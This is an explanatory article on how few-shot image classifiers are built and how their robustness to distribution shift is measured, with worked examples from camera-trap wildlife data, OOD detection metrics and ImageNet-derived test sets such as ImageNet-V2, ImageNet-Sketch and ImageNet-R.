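# Robustness of few-shot image classifiers under distribution shift, and the out-of-distribution datasets that test it

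## How an image classifier is built from a few labelled images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ocelot" or "cow". Developers usually make one by training a neural network on a large number of labelled pictures. Labelling is slow and expensive, and for rare things few pictures may exist. Few-shot classification aims to work with only a handful of labelled images per class. A developer takes a model already trained on a huge general collection, a stage called pre-training, and adapts it to the new task with the few labelled images available.

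The classifier often has to work on images that differ systematically from its training images. They may come from another place or another camera, or be drawings instead of photographs. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and a classifier is robust, roughly speaking, if the shift doesn't reduce its accuracy much.

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, and use software to sort the photographs by species. Suppose a team has labelled about 1,400 photographs from its existing cameras and wants to use a classifier trained on them at sites with newly installed cameras. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sets for this kind of problem, lists what changes from one camera to the next: light, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation, and how often each animal appears. The team needs to know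 how much accuracy the classifier loses at the new sites, and whether it loses more because it was trained on so few pictures.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a block of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives the layout as height by width by three colour channels, with values from 0 to 255 in the common 8-bit format. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical input size, therefore holds 150,528 numbers.

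A classifier processes an image in two stages. First, a large neural network, called the encoder, turns the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called the feature vector. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) compares networks whose feature vectors have 384, 768 or 2,048 entries. A single entry does not have to mean anything to a person, but images with similar content should have similar vectors.

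The second stage, the head, is usually very simple. For each class it multiplies every entry of the feature vector by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = Wz + b$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector, $W$ holds one row of weights per class, $b$ holds one constant per class, and $s$ is the list of class scores. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

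The two main encoder designs are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the picture and builds up from local patterns to larger ones. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer and a naming shorthand that researchers still use. In this shorthand, "ViT-B/16" is a vision transformer of the "Base" size, with about 86 million weights and patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

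Two measures of accuracy are common. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Average per-class accuracy is the average of the shares calculated separately for each class, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

The choice between top-1 accuracy and average per-class accuracy matters a great deal for camera-trap photographs. In the wildlife set that Koh and colleagues prepared, 34% of the photographs contain no animal, and "empty" is one of the 182 classes. A classifier that labels every photograph "empty" would have a top-1 accuracy of 34%, but an average per-class accuracy of about 0.55%, because it would get one class entirely right and the other 181 entirely wrong. The per-class average also has a weakness, because one lucky answer on a species with only two or three test photographs can move it as much as many correct answers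 on a common animal.

### Three kinds of pre-training

Fourteen hundred photographs are far too few to train an encoder's 86 million weights from scratch. Pre-training on other images gives those weights a useful starting point. There are three main kinds of pre-training.

**Supervised pre-training** relies on human labels. The standard source is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs behind the yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe. The usual version has 1,000 classes, and *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives its split: 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images for choosing settings, and 100,000 test images. A larger version, ImageNet-21k, has 21,000 classes and 14 million images. Training goes in small steps. The network computes class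 probabilities for a batch of pictures, the training program takes minus the logarithm of the probability on each correct class as the error, and it then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Once this is over, the developer discards the 1,000-class head and keeps the encoder. (ImageNet also serves as a task in its own right, so the same name can refer to the source of a model's pre-training or to its exam.)

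**Self-supervised pre-training** uses pictures without labels. It trains a network to produce nearly the same output for two altered versions of one photograph. DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, cuts several crops from each picture, two large and the rest small. A "student" network processes all the crops, while a "teacher" network processes only the large ones. Training pushes the student's output on each crop towards the teacher's output on a different, large crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, so DINO applies two corrections to the teacher's outputs. One keeps any single entry from dominating, and the other keeps the entries from becoming nearly equal.

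*Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022) introduced MSN, which drops patches from one version of a picture and trains the encoder so that the vector of the incomplete version matches that of the complete one. On ImageNet, MSN with a ViT-B/16 encoder reached a top-1 accuracy of 49.8% from one labelled image per class and 65.5% from five. DINO, with the same architecture, reached 41.8% and 61.4%. A masked autoencoder, which has to rebuild the missing pixels, reached 8.2% and 40.5%. All three encoders were pre-trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so the large differences at one image per class come mostly from what the pre-training put into the feature vectors.

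The classifier built on MSN needs few labels but relies on many pictures, because MSN's encoder was pre-trained on the ImageNet training images without their labels. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) objects to a related practice in few-shot research, pre-training on pictures from the same domain as the task. Even if the classes differ, the model is then not quite learning from scarce data in that domain. The wildlife case is less open to this objection because ImageNet is not a collection of camera-trap photographs.

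**Pre-training on images and captions** is the third kind, and CLIP is its best-known example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million pictures paired with their accompanying text from the internet. They trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, that output vectors of the same length. Each training step compares every picture with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then changes the weights to make the true pairs more similar and the mismatched ones less so.

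### Classifying from class names alone

CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples from the task, which is called zero-shot classification, because its image and text encoders produce comparable vectors. The user writes a short sentence for each class, and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP then assigns the image to the class whose vector is closest to the image's own.

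Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of several hundred. The image encoder turns a photograph into (0.6, 0.8), and the text encoder turns "A photo of an ocelot", "A photo of a cow" and "A photo of an impala" into the vectors in the table. CLIP rescales all its vectors to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The photograph's similarity to the ocelot caption is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

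| Class | Text vector | Cosine with the image | Times 10 | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ocelot | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 9.6 | 81.4% |
| cow | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 8.0 | 16.4% |
| impala | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 6.0 | 2.2% |

The factor of 10 is made up. CLIP learns its multiplier during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. With a factor of 100, the ocelot would get almost all the probability. The multiplier affects how confident the classifier appears but not which class it picks.

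The text vectors act as the rows of $W$ in the formula above, so CLIP's zero-shot classifier is a linear head whose weights come from sentences instead of labelled pictures. Adding a fourth species requires only one more sentence, whose vector becomes a new row of $W$.

The wording of the text prompt affects accuracy somewhat. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and the name alone doesn't distinguish them. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare names, and averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on all of ImageNet's labelled training images.

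Radford and colleagues fitted linear heads to CLIP's feature vectors and counted the labelled images per class that a head needs to match CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which is built from class names. The median across their datasets was 5.4, and ImageNet took 16. They attribute this to the fact that a name states the concept directly. A single photograph labelled "impala" may also show a thorn tree, dry grass and a low sun, and the photograph alone doesn't show which of these the label refers to. But the count ranged from less than one image to 184, depending on the dataset, and zero-shot CLIP did badly on satellite images and on tumours in lymph node tissue.

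"Zero-shot" means only that the classifier was given no labelled images from the task at hand. Its 400 million pre-training images may still have included ocelots.

### Using the labelled images

The two basic ways to build a classifier from a few labelled images are linear probing and fine-tuning. In linear probing, the developer runs each labelled image through the encoder once, stores the feature vectors, and fits only a new head, typically by logistic regression. This uses the same error measure as supervised pre-training, but only $W$ and $b$ change. The stored vectors are called "frozen features" because the encoder's weights stay fixed. In fine-tuning, the developer also attaches a new head, but continues training some or all of the encoder's weights along with it.

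Full fine-tuning fits far more weights to the labelled images than a linear probe does. With 182 classes and a feature vector of 768 entries, a linear probe has 139,776 weights, or about a hundred per image in a set of 1,400. Full fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16 adjusts some 86 million, or more than 60,000 per image.

The evidence is mixed on whether the encoder should stay frozen when there are only a few labelled images. Assran and colleagues warn that encoders which need fine-tuning, such as masked autoencoders, can overfit when labels are scarce, meaning that they fit accidental features of the few training images. With plenty of labels, fine-tuning tends to do better. Radford and colleagues cite earlier work in which it beat linear heads on most datasets. But *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found plain fine-tuning to be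 a surprisingly strong baseline even in few-shot tests. It also found that the choice of pre-trained model matters considerably more than the choice of adaptation method. Its tests did not cover distribution shift, which it lists as a vital direction for further research.

The number of images that counts as "few" varies widely, even within a single study. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) uses training sets ranging from one image per class to 15,000.

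### The wildlife classifier at new cameras

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment almost identical to the wildlife one. They drew 1,370 photographs from a training set of 129,809, with at least one from each of the 182 classes, and fitted a linear probe on frozen MSN features. The average per-class accuracy was 14.2% at cameras that had supplied none of the training photographs. Full fine-tuning on all 129,809 photographs gave 40.0%, though this changed the method as well as the number of photographs. Zero-shot CLIP, with no labelled photographs, reached 16.8%.

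The classifier trained on 1,370 photographs does poorly at the new sites, but with so little training it might do poorly anywhere. Testing it on unseen photographs from the old cameras too can show whether the new sites lower its accuracy. Averaged over three training sets of 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 photographs, the MSN classifier scored 24.8% at the old cameras and 19.7% at the new ones, a drop of about five points.

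MSN's five-point drop is hard to interpret because the two sets of test photographs differ in difficulty, at least for CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP scored 9.7% on the photographs from the old cameras and 16.8% on those from the new ones. It had no training photographs from either group, so the gap can't be due to which cameras supplied the training data. One likely reason is that the two sets do not contain the same species, as Koh and colleagues point out about their splits. If the new-camera photographs are also easier for MSN, the five-point drop understates the effect of changing cameras.

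## What counts as out-of-distribution for an image classifier

The new cameras in the wildlife example differ from the old ones in at least two ways. Their pictures look different, and they capture a different mix of species. Both differences are distribution shifts, but they affect a classifier differently and need different remedies. Distinguishing them requires some notation.

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that a source of labelled pictures yields image $x$ with label $y$. A distribution shift means that this probability differs between the training source and the test source. It splits into factors in two ways:

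$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often the image appears, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the label given the image. $P(y)$ is how common the class is, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of images within that class. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes the three standard kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

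| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A new camera takes its night pictures in infrared, but an ocelot is still an ocelot |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Margays, another spotted cat, are far more common at the new site, but each species looks as it did before |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | A second team writes "empty" for pictures that show only a tail, where the first team wrote "ocelot" |

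Label shift is easy to underestimate because the classes themselves look the same as before. Suppose a photo of an ocelot is twice as likely as a photo of a margay to be blurred in a certain way. If the two species are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that a photo with this blur shows an ocelot. At a site with nine margays for every ocelot, the probability falls to 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 1 × 9) = 2/11, or about 18%, so the best answer becomes "margay".

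If the team knows how common each species is at the new site, it can correct for label shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual method, which weights each training example by $P_{\text{test}}(y)/P_{\text{train}}(y)$. For concept shift, they see no clear solution other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the pictures. The team therefore needs to know which kind of shift has occurred, as well as that one has. For this reason, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built a system that tells label shift from covariate shift in X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

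Castro and colleagues also suggest deciding whether covariate shift or label shift is the more natural description by asking whether digitally editing the image could change the label. If a doctor rates a skin lesion "suspicious" by eye, an edit might change the rating, so the image causes the label. An edit would not change a biopsy result, because the disease causes both the result and the look of the lesion. If the disease becomes more common, the task of predicting the biopsy result undergoes label shift.

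Covariate shift requires $P(y \mid x)$ to be the same in the training and test sources, but $P(y \mid x)$ is undefined for images that the training source never produces. A camera trap, for example, never produces a pencil drawing of a cow. For the drawing, $P(x, y)$ and $P(x)$ are both zero under the camera-trap distribution, so their ratio, $P(y \mid x)$, has no value. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes arbitrary whenever test images fall where the training source has no probability. Camera-trap data alone therefore can't determine whether the drawing keeps its label. People assume it does because they would call the drawn animal a cow.

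Chen and Xia fix this by pairing training images with nearby test images and comparing the labels within each pair. They choose the pairs by optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total distance. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on how the distance between two images is measured.

### Shapes, colours and three finer kinds of shift

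Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe shifts in terms of image attributes, such as species, camera and time of day. One of these attributes is the label. They assume that a given combination of attributes always produces the same range of pictures, and that only the frequencies of the combinations change. Their scheme doesn't cover concept shift, because a change in the labelling rules breaks that assumption.

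Their running example is dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes. The task is to name the shape, which is an ellipse, heart or square coloured red, green or blue. All nine combinations are equally common in the test set. The counts below are invented and assume a training set of 900 images.

- **Spurious correlation:** 280 of the 300 ellipses are blue, 280 of the 300 hearts are red and 280 of the 300 squares are green. A classifier that goes by colour alone is right on 93% of the training images and on 33% of the test images.
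- **Low-data drift:** Only 10 of the 900 images are red, against a third of the test images. The classifier has seen red shapes, but hardly any.
- **Unseen data shift:** No training image is red. Formally, $P_{\text{train}}(\text{red}) = 0$ while $P_{\text{test}}(\text{red}) > 0$.

For unseen data shift, Wiles and colleagues also require the training set to contain at least two other colours, so that it shows colour can vary while the shape stays the same. They apply the scheme to the wildlife photographs too, with the camera's location as the attribute, so a new camera is an unseen data shift. If a team has only one camera, a new one doesn't count as unseen data shift, because the team's photographs don't show how an ocelot looks against a different background.

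Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. Pre-training and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) often helped, but the best method depended on the dataset and the kind of shift.

### Recognising known classes and rejecting unknown ones

In every case so far, the correct label was on the classifier's list, but much of the research that uses the term "out-of-distribution" deals with images whose correct label is missing from it. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic shift and defines it as training and test sources that share no labels. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs can't label an aeroplane correctly, so the best it can do is abstain.

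The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers two tasks. OOD generalisation means correctly labelling familiar classes when they look different from the training images. OOD detection means recognising that an image belongs to a new class and giving it no label. Research on robustness to distribution shift is mostly about generalisation.

Confusing the two tasks is a problem because the same behaviour can be right for one and wrong for the other. A system that rejects a drawing of a cow has detected a change of style but failed to recognise a cow. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore includes a combined test, "full-spectrum" detection, in which a system should accept known classes in unfamiliar styles and reject only unknown classes.

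A detector gives each image a score and accepts the image if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. Two measures are standard:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random unknown-class image. Guessing gives 50%.
- **FPR95** is a false-positive rate at 95% recall. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known-class images, then counts the share of unknown-class images that it accepts as well. Lower is better.

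Suppose five known-class images score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and two unknown-class images score 0.70 and 0.30. The known image has the higher score in 8 of the 10 known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. To accept at least 95% of the five known images, the detector must accept all five, which puts the threshold at 0.40. At that threshold it accepts the unknown image at 0.70 and rejects the one at 0.30, so FPR95 is 50%.

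Papers differ in which group they count as "positive". *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) uses the definition above. *GP-Adapter* (2026) treats the unknown images as positive, so its threshold has to reject 95% of them, and the false positives are the known images it also rejects. In the example, rejecting both unknowns means rejecting every image that scores 0.70 or lower, which includes two of the five known images. Under this definition FPR95 is 40%, while the AUROC is still 80%.

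Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that an ordinary classifier can detect out-of-distribution images at all. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on distance between feature vectors had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' feature vectors were close to the cats'. Scores based on uncertainty can also fail, because a classifier can be unsure about a blurred cat but may confidently mislabel an aeroplane.

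### Few-shot detection, and known classes in the "unknown" pictures

In few-shot OOD detection, the model gets a few labelled images of each known class and usually no images from outside those classes. The common version of the test uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder as the model, and 1 to 16 labelled images per class. The unknown images are plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surface patterns from Textures.

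*Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares zero-shot CLIP with LoCoOp, a method that replaces the hand-written words in the text prompt with learned vectors. LoCoOp also uses patches of the training images that don't resemble the labelled object as stand-ins for unknown objects, and trains the model to favour no class on them. With one image per class and the same scoring rule for both methods, LoCoOp lowered the average FPR95 on the four collections from 44.5% to 40.5%. On five harder tests, apparently also with one image per class, it raised the average FPR95 from 45.4% to 56.1%. Most of that increase came from two small tests built from 10 and 20 ImageNet classes. On the three larger tests, LoCoOp was 1.5 to 3.7 points worse than zero-shot CLIP.

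The wildlife photographs show a similar conflict between classifying known animals and detecting unknown ones. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) treated 91 of the animal classes as known and the rest as unknown. They trained CoOp, a simpler prompt-learning method, with 16 images per class. Its accuracy on known animals at new cameras was 41.4%, compared with 14.7% for zero-shot CLIP, but its AUROC for detecting the unknown classes was lower, at 71.4% compared with 76.4% for zero-shot CLIP with the same kind of score.

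Many detection results also rest on faulty test sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) searched 400 random pictures from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet for objects from its 1,000 classes. Leaving out unclear cases, it found such objects in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 57.0% from Species and 25.6% from Textures, but only 2.5% of the plant pictures from iNaturalist. Some categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other pictures happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

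Out-of-distribution test images that also contain an object from a training class can penalise good recognition. In one example, a vision transformer confidently classified a picture of a flying fox as "orange" because there were oranges behind the animal. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, so the confidence was justified, but the test counted it as an error. A weaker network misclassified the scene as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct rejection.

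The problem also makes low error rates hard to interpret. LoCoOp with 16 images per class accepts 33.4% of the Places pictures, compared with 44.7% for zero-shot CLIP. But more than half of the Places pictures contain a known object. Even if LoCoOp rejected every picture without a known object, it could accept at most about 60% of the pictures with one, so part of its low error rate comes from rejecting things it should recognise. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use Places and Textures.

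Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture by hand. ImageNet's "orangutan" class carries the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they also ruled out Sumatran orangutans as out-of-distribution examples because the everyday word covers both.

### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference distribution, so a claim that an image is OOD is incomplete unless it names that distribution. For example, NINCO's images are OOD for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a different set of images would be OOD for a model trained on orchids and mushrooms.

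Modern models are trained in several stages, so there are several possible reference distributions. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD with respect to one stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, so the same input can be ID for pre-training and OOD for a later stage. Because this definition applies to single inputs, an input can count as OOD even when the source hasn't changed. An ocelot photographed upside down is unlikely under almost any source, but an unchanged source will produce one now and then. One such picture is therefore weak evidence of a distribution shift, which is a difference between two sources. Li, Lu and colleagues also distinguish outliers from distribution shift.

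For a few-shot classifier, "out-of-distribution" could be defined relative to the few labelled images, the population they came from, or the pre-training data. The table applies each definition to three hard cases.

| Test image | Relative to the few labelled images | Relative to their population | Relative to the pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sketch of a cow, shown to CLIP after adaptation on photographs | Unlike them | OOD | Probably ID |
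| A known animal at a new camera, with an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet | Unlike them | OOD | OOD, but so are pictures from the old cameras |
| A fresh photograph collected by ImageNet's own recipe, shown to CLIP after adaptation on a few ImageNet pictures | Unlike them | ID by design, slightly OOD in practice | Probably ID |

The few labelled images are a poor reference for deciding what is out-of-distribution (OOD). With only one labelled picture of an impala, every other impala picture differs from the reference and would count as OOD. Studies usually use the population the labelled images were drawn from, so in-distribution (ID) accuracy means accuracy on new pictures from the same source, gathered in the same way.

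CLIP was pre-trained on pictures from the internet, where sketches are common, so a sketch that is OOD for the labelled photographs is probably familiar to the encoder. Similarity alone doesn't explain CLIP's success on such images, however. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports little loss after removing the pre-training pictures closest to the test images. When CLIP is used zero-shot, there are no labelled images, and so no population from which they were drawn, so the pre-training data are the only reference for what counts as OOD. Outsiders often can't inspect those data because, as Lin and colleagues point out, most leading vision-language models are closed or share only their weights.

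Whether a new camera counts as OOD depends on how the team defines the population. If the population is "photographs from our existing cameras", the new camera is OOD. If the team placed its cameras at random across a reserve and defines the population as "photographs from anywhere in the reserve", photographs from another random site belong to the same population. The pictures and the drop in accuracy are the same under both definitions, but under the wider one the drop is a sampling problem, because the team has thousands of photographs from only a small sample of sites. Robustness tests normally use the narrower definition, so the new camera counts as OOD in them.

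**The fresh ImageNet photograph.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new pictures by following ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, a similar range of upload dates and the same instructions to the people checking labels. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. They split the change in error into three parts:

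$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L$ is the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions behind them. The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning models on the old test set. The second is the effect of a change in distribution. The third is chance in drawing the new pictures, which accounts for about one percentage point either way with 10,000 pictures. Tuning should have hurt the newest models most, but they lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. That left a change in distribution as the explanation, though the researchers had tried hard to avoid one.

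Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the accuracy drop to how the new pictures were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of human checkers who agreed with the label, using about ten checkers per picture. With so few checkers, some doubtful pictures get high agreement by chance, and more of these entered the new set because it was drawn from an unfiltered pool with many doubtful pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The new set is in-distribution if judged by how it was collected, but a small flaw in the filtering still made it harder.

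### Telling a shift from a small sample

Suppose a team's only labelled picture of an impala shows it facing away from the camera at dusk, half hidden by a thorn bush. A classifier trained on it will get many other impala pictures from the same cameras wrong because most of them look quite different, even though the distribution hasn't changed. Dusk and "impala" go together perfectly in this sample, much as blue and "ellipse" did above, but the correlation would mostly disappear with more pictures. The spurious correlation that Wiles and colleagues describe is in the source distribution, so it would persist even with a thousand more pictures. They therefore treat training set size as a separate condition, not a kind of shift.

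Accuracy at the new cameras mixes the two problems together. Testing at the old cameras as well separates them, as these invented figures show:

| | 1 image per class | 500 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at old cameras (ID) | 42% | 88% |
| Accuracy at new cameras (OOD) | 40% | 70% |
| Errors at old cameras | 58 points | 12 points |
| Extra errors at new cameras | 2 points | 18 points |

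The classifier trained on one image per class has an error rate of 60% at the new cameras and 58% at the old ones, so its errors come mainly from too little training data, not from the change of camera. The OOD accuracies alone don't show this. The classifier trained on 500 images per class is far more accurate at both groups of cameras, but its accuracy drops much more when the camera changes.

A small gap between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a classifier is robust in a useful sense, since one that guesses at random has no gap. A small gap can also be noise. With 1,000 test pictures in each group, the two-point gap in the table has a 95% margin of about 4.3 points either way. That margin leaves out the variation from which training pictures the team happened to label. Repeating the experiment with different draws of training pictures helps account for that variation.

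When the two groups of test pictures differ in difficulty, as they seem to in the wildlife sets, one remedy is to train a second classifier on the same small number of pictures from the new cameras. If it scored 52% on the new cameras' test pictures and the first classifier scored 40%, training on pictures from the original cameras instead would have lowered accuracy by 12 points, even though the first classifier's scores on the two groups differed by only 2 points.

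The wildlife results of Noda and colleagues show low accuracy with almost no gap between old and new cameras. CoOp, trained with 16 images per class, scored 40.8% on pictures from the old cameras, which supplied its training images, and 41.4% on pictures from the new ones. The change of cameras may still have hurt accuracy, because the new-camera pictures again appear to be easier. Zero-shot CLIP scored 7.6% on the old-camera pictures and 14.7% on the new-camera ones, so CoOp improved on it by 33 points at the old cameras and 27 points at the new ones.

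## Test sets derived from ImageNet

Researchers who compare methods mostly use ready-made test sets. The best-known ones use ImageNet's class names, so researchers can test any classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes on them without retraining it. In the few-shot version, a researcher trains a classifier on a few ordinary ImageNet photographs per class, then tests it on one of the shifted sets. Singh and colleagues did this with 1, 5 and about 13 images per class, and reported the average accuracy over five sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. These sets differ from ImageNet in very different ways, so the average is hard to interpret without knowing how each one was made.

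### ImageNet-V2: the original recipe repeated

ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs, ten for each of the 1,000 classes, which Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's procedure. They built three versions from the same pool of candidates, using different standards for the share of human checkers who had accepted a photograph's label.

| Version | Average share of checkers accepting the label | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the original set |
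|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every photograph | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Ten most accepted per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels in all three versions are correct, as far as manual review could ensure, but accuracy varies by almost 14 points between them. The convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet competition winner, differ by about as much. "ImageNet-V2" without further detail usually means the matched version.

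The matched version has the selection bias that Engstrom and colleagues identified. In their example, one pile holds trick coins that always land heads, another holds fair coins, and every coin is tossed ten times. About one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads every time, so its record will be the same as a trick coin's. These fair coins correspond to the doubtful photographs that got into the new set.

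Their simplified model shows how much this matters. Let $s$ be the share of all people who would accept a photograph's label, and let $n$ be the number of checkers. If the values of $s$ in the unfiltered pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the new set is a mixture:

$$p_{\text{V2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

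With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten checkers, 71% of the new set looks like ImageNet and 29% looks like the unfiltered pool. With forty checkers, the 29% would fall to 9%. The real data behave as the model predicts. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the selection with only five checkers per photograph, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14.

Most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 is therefore a side effect of how its images were selected, so the set is a poor measure of how much distribution shift lowers accuracy. It is still useful for comparing classifiers, because the doubtful photographs make the test harder for all of them. Recht and colleagues found that models ranked almost the same on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test set.

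### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R: drawings and other renditions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test whether a network recognises an object's overall shape. They argued that convolutional networks rely too much on colour and small patches of texture, which black-and-white drawings mostly lack. The set has about 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes, roughly the size of ImageNet's validation set. They collected the sketches through image searches for "sketch of" plus the class name, then cleaned the results by hand.

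AlexNet correctly classifies 56.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, but an AlexNet that Wang and colleagues tested on the sketches scored 12.0%. Texture seems to be part of the reason. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) describes training AlexNet on images distorted by filters with random weights, which change the texture but largely keep the shapes. This raised accuracy on the sketches from 10.3% to 18.1%, but most of the loss remained.

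Some of those errors come from flaws in the test set. ImageNet has separate classes for Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which are hard to tell apart even in a photograph, and a rough drawing may not contain enough detail to distinguish them. The cleaning also left problems in the dataset. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reused the line drawings in their own test set for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, and had to leave out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that contained the wrong pictures.

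Their own set, ImageNet-R (R for "renditions"), has 30,000 images in 200 classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's checkers had instructions to accept only photographs and reject paintings and drawings, so its training images include few renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to pick out the images that did show lighthouses, and had graduate students check the result. They used only 200 classes, partly to avoid the terrier problem and partly because some things, such as strawberries, are much easier to find as art than others, such as radiators.

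A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. This 56-point increase in error reflects changes in more than style. A plush lion has different proportions from a live one, and Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench* that ImageNet-R includes large changes of shape and perspective. The mix of changes hardly matters to a team that only wants to know whether a classifier copes with unusual renditions, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know why the classifier fails.

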